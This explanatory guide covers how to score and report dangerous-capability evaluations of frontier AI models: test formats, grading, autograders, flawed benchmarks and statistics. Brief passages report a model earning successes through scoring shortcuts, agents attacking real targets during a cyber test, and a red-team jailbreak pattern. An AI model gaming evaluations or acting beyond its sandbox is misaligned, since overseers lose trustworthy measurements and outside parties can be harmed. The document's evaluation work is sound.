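# How to report dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models: scoring, human baselines and fair comparisons

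## What a published evaluation result is made of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, breaking into a computer network, or carrying out AI research without people. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before they release a new model and publish the results in a report, usually called a "system card" or "model card". Government institutes and independent organisations run tests too. The published result is often a single figure, such as the percentage of correct answers, which depends on many choices by the people who ran the test.

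*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment still leaves its user without centrifuges or fissile material, but working out why a virus culture keeps dying may remove the obstacle that was holding a novice back. Test designers therefore target the steps where they expect an attacker to get stuck. They often choose laboratory troubleshooting, because bench skills are hard to learn from books.

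### Who runs the tests, and what the results decide

Developers have the fullest access to their own models and the most direct interest in the outcome. Among governments, Britain has gone furthest in building a testing body. Its AI Security Institute (AISI, called the "AI Safety Institute" until February 2025) has been hiring evaluators since November 2023, and its tests cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, and models that act autonomously. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The Associated Press found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). In August 2026 the White House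 finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But outside readers learn little from a test if the government does not publish the results.

Independent evaluators fill part of the gap. SecureBio works on biological risks. METR, which studies how much work models can do on their own, accepts access and free computing from the companies but no payment for its evaluations. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report this spring. The companies give such access voluntarily. They can limit it, as the Associated Press points out, and can stop the evaluations altogether. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, therefore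 asks every evaluator to disclose its relationship with the developer.

The results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections. In her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind explained that her company's tests are meant to trigger some time before a model's abilities become "critical", meaning exploitable for real harm. When they trigger, the company has committed to new measures for deploying or securing the model, which take time and money. If the model scores low, the company can go ahead under the protections it already has.

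### Four kinds of test

A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its responses. An agentic task gives the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as going from initial access to a simulated company network to full control of it. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model however they like, looking for harmful behaviour or ways around its safeguards. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

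DualChem is a recent benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and the best of roughly 30 models scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Red-teaming can produce findings that a percentage would not convey well. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material across the malicious cyber queries in the test.

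Uplift studies come closest to measuring what policymakers want to know. CSIS compares two. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model.) In the other, 153 people did laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages. The findings are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks, but a headline about "biological uplift" could be based on either study.

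### One score, taken apart

Suppose a developer announces that "the model scored 56% on a laboratory troubleshooting test", which is a typical way to report a result. The test has 50 items (questions or tasks), and each describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. A run is one attempt by the model at one item.

"The model" is ambiguous. Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, so the testers may have used an earlier version. They may also have tested it with or without its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Safeguards can change the score a lot. If the model refused ten of the 50 questions and the scorers marked each refusal as wrong, a score of 56% means it correctly answered 28 of the 40 questions it attempted, or 70%. Anyone who got past the safeguards would have a model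 that performs closer to 70%. Readers therefore need to know which version produced the score and whether it refused any questions.

A result also depends on the test items and their format. If each question has four answer options, blind guessing earns 25%, so a model that knew the answers to about 41% of the questions and guessed at the rest would score 56%. If the model had to write its own answers, guessing would earn almost nothing. Readers also can't tell from the label "laboratory troubleshooting" whether the questions concern viruses or routine work with yeast. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, asks developers to print at least one sample item and state whether it is typical. That seems a modest request, since a reader who has seen no questions can hardly judge what a score of 56% means.

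A result also depends on the model's harness and budget. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, lets it retry, and runs the loop in which it acts and sees what happened. The budget is the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), turns or attempts, or the amount of time or money, that the model may use on an item. Choosing both well is a large part of elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. OpenAI notes that on AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the largest budget AISI tried. Troubleshooting questions may well be less sensitive to budget than a long intrusion, but a reader can't tell from the headline whether the model could search the literature or whether its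 score had levelled off when the testers stopped.

The choice of tools can also be a safety matter for testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation, to match what an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and has since tightened internet access, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The precaution is clearly right, but some later scores may come from models with less access than a real attacker would give them.

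A person, a program or another language model then had to grade the answers, and the grading rule matters as much as the grader's competence. Suppose each answer consists of six steps. A model that gets five steps right on every question scores 83% if the grader awards a point per step, and zero if the grader accepts only complete answers. Both rules are defensible, since one wrong step can ruin a laboratory experiment, but a novice with five correct steps may find the sixth elsewhere. Readers therefore can't interpret the 56% without knowing what earned credit.

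An average score can also hide how results vary across items and attempts. Suppose the model tried each of the 50 items ten times, and the grader passed 280 of the 500 runs. One model could reach that total by solving 28 items every time and the other 22 never, and another by solving every item a little more than half the time. The two would be about equally useful to a user who asks once, but a user who asks ten times and can recognise a good answer could use the second model to solve nearly the whole test.

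A score of 56% can't be judged high or low without a comparison. This is usually a human baseline, the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test. The model's score looks reassuring if biology undergraduates average 60%, but alarming if specialists with doctorates average 40%. The description matters because an "expert" might be a virologist answering questions in her own specialty or a chemist rushing through questions outside his. Readers need to know who took the test and whether they had the same time and tools as the model.

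The last part is the developer's conclusion, typically that the model does not give novices meaningful help towards a weapon. To judge it, a reader would want to know what score would have led to the opposite conclusion, and whether the developer set that score beforehand. In a sample write-up by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer registers in advance that anything below 60%, the novices' score, will count as strong evidence that the capability is absent. Our 56% would fall just below that threshold, but on a short test. ISED calculates that a model with 83 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for our 28 correct answers out of 50 gives a range from about 42% to 69%, and 60% is well inside it.

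Even a reliable score would not fully measure the risk a model poses in the real world. When the British government published AISI's survey of two years of testing, it stressed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the results came from controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk. Troubleshooting is only one obstacle for a would-be attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and patience.

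### Overstating and understating

Any of these choices can make a result overstate or understate a model's abilities. METR's test of GPT-5.4 nearly produced an overstated result. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes through shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

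A result can understate a model's abilities if the budget is too small, the harness is clumsy, the scorers count a refusal as ignorance, or the answer key contains mistakes.

A company has less incentive to correct an understated score in safety testing than in marketing. If it wants to advertise its model's programming skill and gets a disappointing score, it will check the harness and rerun the test until the score reflects, or exaggerates, what the model can do. Rivals and customers have good reason to catch an exaggeration. In safety testing, a low score lets the company release the model without further protections, so nobody with a launch date to meet has a commercial reason to ask whether the score is too low. McCaslin and colleagues recall Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A dangerous-capability evaluation resembles an emissions test more than a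 top-speed trial, because the manufacturer wants a low result. Even an honest team that follows all its own rules will understate its model's abilities if, in a hurry, it investigates surprisingly high scores but accepts the low ones it hoped for.

The two kinds of score also differ in what they can prove. If a model carries out a dangerous task without cheating, it is capable of that task. If it fails, the cause may be the model or the set-up, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability. That is probably too strong as practical advice, since a model that fails very easy questions after a serious effort to help it is likely to be weak at the hard ones. But it is the right default for a middling score like 56%. Attackers are not limited to the evaluator's budget, and a developer that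 has published a model for anyone to download cannot take it back if someone finds a better harness six months later.

Overstating a model's danger can also do harm by delaying or restricting a useful model. In computer security, restrictions also shut out defenders, who use the same skills as intruders to find flaws and repair them first. This kind of error is at least likely to be challenged, because a developer that believes a test has exaggerated its model's danger will say so and pay for further testing that might confirm it.

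## How answers and task attempts are graded

A test's format affects a model's score because it determines what the model must produce to earn credit.

### Choosing from a list

Single-answer multiple choice is the easiest format to grade because a program can compare one letter with the answer key, without any judgement. But scores have a guessing floor, the score expected from blind guessing, which is 1/n on questions with n options. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. The 56% score in the earlier example corresponds to knowing about 41% of the answers with four options, but would correspond to about 51% with ten.

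That correction assumes that the model knows nothing about the questions it can't answer. A model that knew only 12% of the answers would score about 56% if it could rule out two of the four options on every other question and guess between the remaining two. Ruling out options takes some knowledge, but someone troubleshooting a failed experiment has to find the explanation without a list that includes it. The wording of the options can also give an answer away. McCaslin and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests may contain patterns that help a model pick the right option, and that scores on them may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended questions. Since most of these faults inflate scores, a low multiple-choice score is fairly good evidence of weakness, much better than a high score is of danger.

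In a select-all-that-apply test, the model must mark every correct option and no wrong ones. Four options allow 15 selections, so a random guess is right less than 7% of the time. The format also magnifies differences in knowledge. A model that judges each of four statements correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole set right on 52% of questions. If its accuracy per statement rises to 90%, its score rises to 66%. However, a model that finds three of the four causes of a failed experiment gets no credit.

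### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a single-answer version in its April 2025 report on o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. A reader of that report would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting.

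SecureBio published its recommended method, select-all, after OpenAI's report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when SecureBio tested them that way, so the newer model got about a quarter more questions right.

The single-answer format could hide such a gain because it gives no credit for knowledge beyond what a model needs to find one right option. Suppose a question has two correct statements, one obvious and one obscure, and the older model recognises only the obvious one while the newer model recognises both. If the single-answer version offers the obvious statement among several wrong ones, both models earn the point, but only the newer model earns it in the select-all version.

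Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which scores are so close to a test's ceiling that it no longer separates models. A ceiling of 59% would be low, but possible if many of the remaining questions had faulty answer keys or required something neither model could do. Chance may also have contributed to the tie. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions, which weakens any claim about how much harder the select-all format is, such as one based on the drop from 59% to 35%. It barely affects the finding that o3 beat o1 when both took the same test in the harder format.

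Both versions were in use in spring 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported single-answer results and Anthropic reported select-all results for Claude Opus 4, all under some version of the same test's name. Reed and colleagues add human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, but note that the humans took the harder version. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used only the text questions, leaving out the 172 of 279 questions that need images, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test. A fair write-up needs such a warning whenever it departs from the designers' method. OpenAI gave a clear one in the o3 report for a different test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

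### Written answers

Short-answer questions have no options for a model to guess from or use as hints, but the grader has to decide whether an answer in different words matches the key. The AI Security Institute advises question writers to spell out what counts as correct, partially correct and incorrect, because people and automated graders will otherwise grade the same answer differently. If the key is too strict, a capable model can fail for giving the right quantity in other units. A loose key can give credit for an obvious guess, such as "contamination" when the expected diagnosis is a particular kind of contamination.

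Longer answers need a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for awarding marks. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the institute built such tests. In one task, a model must write step-by-step instructions for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. The model has to choose a suitable method, put the steps in order and say what to do when something goes wrong.

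The institute gives each answer two scores. The first, the end-to-end score, runs from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The grader works upwards and stops at the first missing requirement. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail if someone followed it, while a plan that scores 5 or above counts as "feasible". Two plans that omit the same early component might both get 2, even if one would otherwise have scored 3 and the other 8. The institute therefore also gives a partial-credit score, which lists all the requirements together and makes each worth one to four points.

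Both scores depend on how well the experts who wrote the rubric foresaw the possible answers. A model that proposes a valid method missing from the rubric gets a low score. Fluent writing can also inflate scores. McCaslin and colleagues report that some test designers found select-all questions harder for models than open-ended ones, because good prose could make up for limited knowledge in open-ended answers.

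### Full completion and partial credit in agentic tasks

In agentic tasks, a program usually checks the outcome, so fluent writing doesn't raise the score. The program might test whether the model found a secret string on a target computer, whether repaired software now works, or whether a finished document contains the right figures. It can still wrongly accept a shortcut (a form of reward hacking) or reject sound work. Designers also have to decide how to score a model that completes most of a task and then stops.

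*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a test of general office work that shows how much scores depend on whether partial progress earns credit. It contains 108 computer workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Its designers report both the share of tasks a model finishes entirely and a partial score that also credits verified intermediate progress. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives both scores for two models. The smaller model scored 18.5% on full completion and 48.4% with partial credit, and the larger scored 21.2% and 53.3%.

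If every task has equal weight, the smaller model's fully completed tasks contributed 18.5 points to its partial score. The other 29.9 points came from tasks it failed to finish, on which it earned an average of about 37% of the available credit. One model's partial score shouldn't be compared with another's full-completion score, because they measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. Its lead over the larger Qwen model is about 51 points using Qwen's full-completion score and about 19 using its partial score. A reader needs to know which kind of score OpenAI used, and on which tasks, before quoting either gap.

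The choice of tasks can also differ. *RSIAgent* (2026) ran only the 82 tasks that work offline. One task produced no valid score because its set-up failed. The researchers counted it as zero, which lowered their averages by at most 1.2 points, and disclosed this. In a smaller test, the same decision could change the result substantially.

Whether full completion or partial credit is the better measure for a dangerous task depends on whether someone could finish what the model started. If an agent working unattended gets nine-tenths of the way into a company's network and stalls, the attack has failed, but a skilled criminal watching it might take over and complete the last step. A developer arguing that its model lacks a capability should therefore publish both scores, because a full-completion score near zero is much less reassuring if the partial score is 50%. But partial credit can overstate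 a model's capability if designers award most of the points for easy opening steps and few for the step that defeats real attackers.

### Human graders and how far they agree

Expert graders are usually the most credible judges of long scientific answers. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state who the graders were, how many took part, how the developer recruited them and whether it trained them. The graders' exact field matters, since a doctorate in microbiology doesn't make someone a good judge of every virology protocol. Developers should also say whether grading was blind, meaning that graders didn't know whether a person or a model had written each answer. Graders who know that a model wrote an answer may look harder for mistakes if they expect models to be unreliable, or fill in missing steps themselves if they are impressed by models.

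Even good graders disagree, and the rule for settling disagreements can change the score. Suppose three experts each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. They all pass 60 answers and all fail 20. On the remaining 20, two say pass and one says fail. The same grades give the model 80% by majority vote, 73% by averaging, and 60% if only unanimous passes count. If the developer throws out the disputed answers, the model scores 75% (60 out of 80).

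None of these rules is always best. A majority can outvote the one specialist who noticed a fatal error, and letting a senior expert decide gives one person a lot of influence. Discarding disputed answers may remove the hardest ones. In a sample write-up by McCaslin and colleagues, the three graders discuss every disputed question for 15 minutes, and the evaluators report that grades differed on 23% of questions and that they excluded 7% of responses in the end. Readers can at least use those two figures to work out how far the exclusions could have moved the result.

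A developer should also report how closely graders agreed before they settled anything. The percentage of matching grades is the obvious measure, but it can be misleading when nearly all answers pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each awards a pass. Suppose two experts grade 100 answers as follows:

| | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail |
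|---|---:|---:|
| First grader: pass | 85 | 5 |
| First grader: fail | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers, so their observed agreement is 0.90. Each passes 90 answers and fails 10. If they had handed out those grades at random, both would have passed an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would have failed it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Their expected agreement by chance is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

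kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts' 0.44 is mediocre because, as the table shows, each failed ten answers but only five of those were the same. If they had instead both passed 45 answers, both failed 45, and disagreed on the other ten, with each expert failing five of them, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.80.

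Because kappa depends heavily on the mix of passes and fails, developers should print the table or at least the pass rates beside it. Evaluators also use Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two graders, and Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers. A high rank correlation doesn't show that grades are accurate, because a grader who gave every answer two points too many would still rank them perfectly. Agreement of any kind doesn't prove that the graders are right, since two experts using the same faulty rubric may make the same mistakes.

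### Autograders

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often use an autograder, a language model that applies the rubric. Autograders have known biases. They may give higher grades to longer answers or to answers from models in their own family, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect the result. They can also give credit for content that an answer doesn't contain. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to name the grading model, describe any changes to it, show an example of its instructions, and say whether they checked its grades against those of experts.

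A check by human experts can show that an autograder is too lenient. In the petunia test, Pencharz and colleagues ran the autograder ten times on each answer and took the median. It rated 86% of the answers from o1-preview, the best of the 2024 models they tested, as feasible. Human experts then regraded a small sample of "feasible" answers from the models and downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the answer called for a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries a new gene into the plant) where the rubric required a named one. The autograder tended to accept such answers.

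The experts reviewed only answers the autograder had called feasible, so they could find excessive leniency but not excessive strictness, and the 70% is not an error rate for all answers. Some downgraded answers may also have stayed above the threshold. The rubric itself may have been at fault, since someone who could carry out the rest of the protocol might not be stopped by having to choose a vector. Still, the gap is so large that anyone who quotes the 86% should also mention the experts' review. Running the autograder ten times couldn't have revealed the problem, because repetition reduces random errors but not consistent leniency.

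*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators compare an autograder with human judgements on a representative sample, including answers the autograder marked as bad. It also recommends using the same rubric and graders for every model in a comparison, and suggests combining several autograders to improve reliability. In July 2025, AISI published a statistical framework for assessing an autograder's reliability while also answering the evaluator's main research question.

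Research on biology tests gives some grounds for optimism about automated grading. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* found in preliminary work that an autograder matched human experts, but it recommended a more rigorous study. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five models and several grading methods with expert grades. One of their test sets, BioTAQ, contains 48 long answers about a specialised biology task, each graded by three experts with doctorates. With a single rubric in a single prompt, GPT-4.1's grades differed from the experts' average by a mean of 12% of the scale. Claude 3.5 Haiku's grades differed by 26% with the same method, so readers need to know which model did the grading.

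Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology missed the expert grade by 19%. GPT-4.1's advantage over them was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders. On a second set, 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, GPT-4.1 missed the expert grade by about 4% of the scale. More elaborate methods, such as automatically optimising the grading instructions, generally did no better than the single rubric and sometimes did much worse.

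An average error of 12% may be harmless or serious, depending on its direction. If an autograder scores some answers too high and others too low, the errors will largely cancel in the model's overall score, but if it always scores too high, the overall score will be inflated. These results also may not carry over to current models. The BioTAQ answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those in a long, polished answer from a frontier system. Pencharz and colleagues found that new disagreements over a rubric tend to appear as newer models write more detailed responses, so a developer that validated its autograder two model generations ago should validate it again.

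Comparable studies of autograders on cyber tasks are hard to find. They are probably needed less, because a program can check whether an agent has captured a secret string. But evaluators who give credit for a promising approach or a well-reasoned plan of attack face the same grading problem as evaluators of biology tasks.

### Faulty items and answer keys

A grader can follow the rules and still produce a wrong score if the answer key is wrong. McCaslin and colleagues note that scores on several biology tests have levelled off well short of 100%, which suggests errors in the tests. They ask developers to say who wrote the key, whether other experts checked it and what happened to ambiguous questions.

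The best-documented cases come from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each one. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and it must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI has used the benchmark to track progress towards autonomous software engineering, which it monitors under its safety policy.

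In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them still had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair would fail if it used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, as in one problem where the tests covered three faults and the description only one.

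The 59.4% is the share of flawed problems among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not in the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that models were failing, and impossible problems are concentrated there. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4% of the full 500. That would be the true share if the other 362 problems were all sound. Some of them may be flawed, but they can't have the same faults at the same rate, because o3 solved them consistently and their tests therefore accept at least some working solutions. Their more likely fault is tests so lax that they pass incomplete fixes, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

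If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a better model could have gained at most 2.7 percentage points. But models did pass some of the nearly impossible problems, and OpenAI found signs that they had seen the solutions in training. Such contamination makes the remaining differences between scores even harder to interpret.

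OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews then covered only the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and in the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, which is 70% of the flagged tasks and 27.4% of the public set. The engineers classed 249 as broken, which is 87% of the flagged tasks and 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public set is broken.

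This time OpenAI calculated the share of broken tasks out of the whole set, which is right for a claim about the benchmark. But it still counted all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so its estimate will be too low if the filter missed many faults. The best score on this set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would still have needed another 8 to 14 percentage points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Lax tests would explain some of those passes. They were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The benchmark therefore overstated ability on some tasks and understated it on others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

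*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of every task, estimated that 15% to 24% are unsolvable because of ambiguities or excessively narrow tests, somewhat lower than OpenAI's figures. The two audits may not disagree by much, because OpenAI also counted tasks with lax tests, which are broken but solvable. Without the tasks whose main fault was lax tests, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23% and 25% of the set. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

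An outsider could do that work because the tasks are public. Developers have good reasons to keep questions about pathogens private, but then nobody outside can discover a faulty answer key unless the developer gives them access. For those tests, the developer should have independent experts check a random sample of all the items, including the ones its model gets right, and should publish the error rate they find.

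## Repeated attempts and statistical uncertainty

A model may succeed at an item on one attempt and fail on the next because its output is partly random. In a long agentic task, one different early step can change the outcome hours later. Evaluators therefore run each item several times and must decide what the runs should measure.

### One attempt or several

The simplest measure is the average success rate, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is c/n. Evaluators also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and sometimes the chance that all k attempts succeed.

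The same n runs can provide estimates of all these quantities, as long as k is no larger than n. Suppose someone picks k of the n runs at random. C(n,k) is the number of possible picks, C(n−c,k) is the number that contain only failures, and C(c,k) is the number that contain only successes. The estimates are then:

at least one success in k attempts = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

success in all k attempts = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

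If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. Of these, 35 contain only failures, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. Only one contains all three successes, so the chance of succeeding every time is 1/120, or about 0.8%. A developer could therefore truthfully report 30%, 71% or 0.8% from the same ten runs.

Calculating 1 − 0.7³ = 66% and 0.3³ = 2.7% treats 30% as the exact success rate. On average, this makes the first figure too low and the second too high, and the error is largest when there are few runs. On a test with many items, evaluators should calculate pass@k for each item before averaging. If a model solves one item in all ten runs and another in none, its average pass@3 is 50%. Pooling the 20 runs and applying the formula once would give 89%.

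Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer loses only time and money when an attempt fails. The single-attempt rate suits an attacker whose first failure would raise the alarm. The rate of success in all k attempts matters if an attacker needs several operations to succeed in a row, such as break-ins at three branches of a company that would shut down its whole network after detecting one. A novice in a laboratory falls between the first two cases, because they can retry unnoticed but each failed attempt may take weeks.

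A persistent attacker can also exploit success rates too low for most tests to detect. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all ten runs of a ten-run test, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from each failure will have a higher chance of success than calculated here.

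An attacker who needs consistent results may gain less from a better model than its average score implies. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes a study that ran 14 leading models five times on each task. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability, which included consistency between runs, improved only slightly.

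If each attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is a/p. A model that succeeds 10% of the time at $10 an attempt costs $100 per success, while one that succeeds 30% of the time at $50 an attempt costs about $167. If each failure also costs the attacker f, for instance because they have to replace an exposed server, the expected cost becomes a/p + f(1 − p)/p. The formula gives no finite estimate for items the model never solved. Evaluators should report how many there were, because leaving them out would make the model look cheaper to use than it is.

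### "The Last Ones"

AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the attacker has to steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software to get data out of a protected database. The network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off security alerts. Pass@k is therefore a natural way to interpret the results, but only for attacks on networks without active defenders.

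In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

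AISI also reported the average number of steps completed in the April test, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for most of that gap. They contributed 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. A reader who saw only the averages might think that Mythos Preview usually got six steps further. Evaluators could help by printing the step count of every run, which takes one line for ten runs.

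Ten runs measure a success rate only roughly. A method for 95% confidence intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repetitions, and Wilson's method comes close to that even with few runs. If a share p of n runs succeed, and z = 1.96, the interval is:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this gives a range from about 11% to 60%. The other quantities are just as uncertain:

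| | Estimate from 3 successes in 10 | If the true rate is 11% | If the true rate is 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success in one attempt | 30% | 11% | 60% |
| At least one success in three | 71% | 29% | 94% |
| Success in all three | 0.8% | 0.1% | 22% |
| Average attempts per success | 3.3 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, while the older version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. This does not establish that the newer version differs from either of them. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), far above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. A model would need at least 9 successes in 10 runs to differ significantly from one with 3. Even the difference between Mythos Preview's three completions in April and none in ten runs by Opus 4.6 is not significant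 (p = 0.21).

A high p-value is not evidence that two models are equal. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated assumption about the success rates and updates it with the data. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, 3 successes in 10 attempts for the earlier version and 6 in 10 for the newer one imply a probability of about 90% that the newer version has the higher rate. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that the newer one was much better at developing exploits. The newer version is probably more capable, but readers should base that conclusion on all this evidence together, not just on the doubling from 3 to 6 successes.

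### Standard errors, related items and paired comparisons

On tests with many items, evaluators can use simpler formulas. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's items as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar items. The standard error measures how far the average score on such a sample typically falls from the average on the whole pool. It equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, where n is the number of items. If every item is simply right or wrong and the model's score is s, this becomes approximately:

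standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For our score of 56% on 50 items, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the interval is 42% to 70%, almost the same as before.

This calculation assumes that the items are independent of one another. Test writers often break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage, experiment or computer system. A model that misunderstands the experiment will probably get all its questions wrong, so five questions about it provide less information than five questions about different experiments. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

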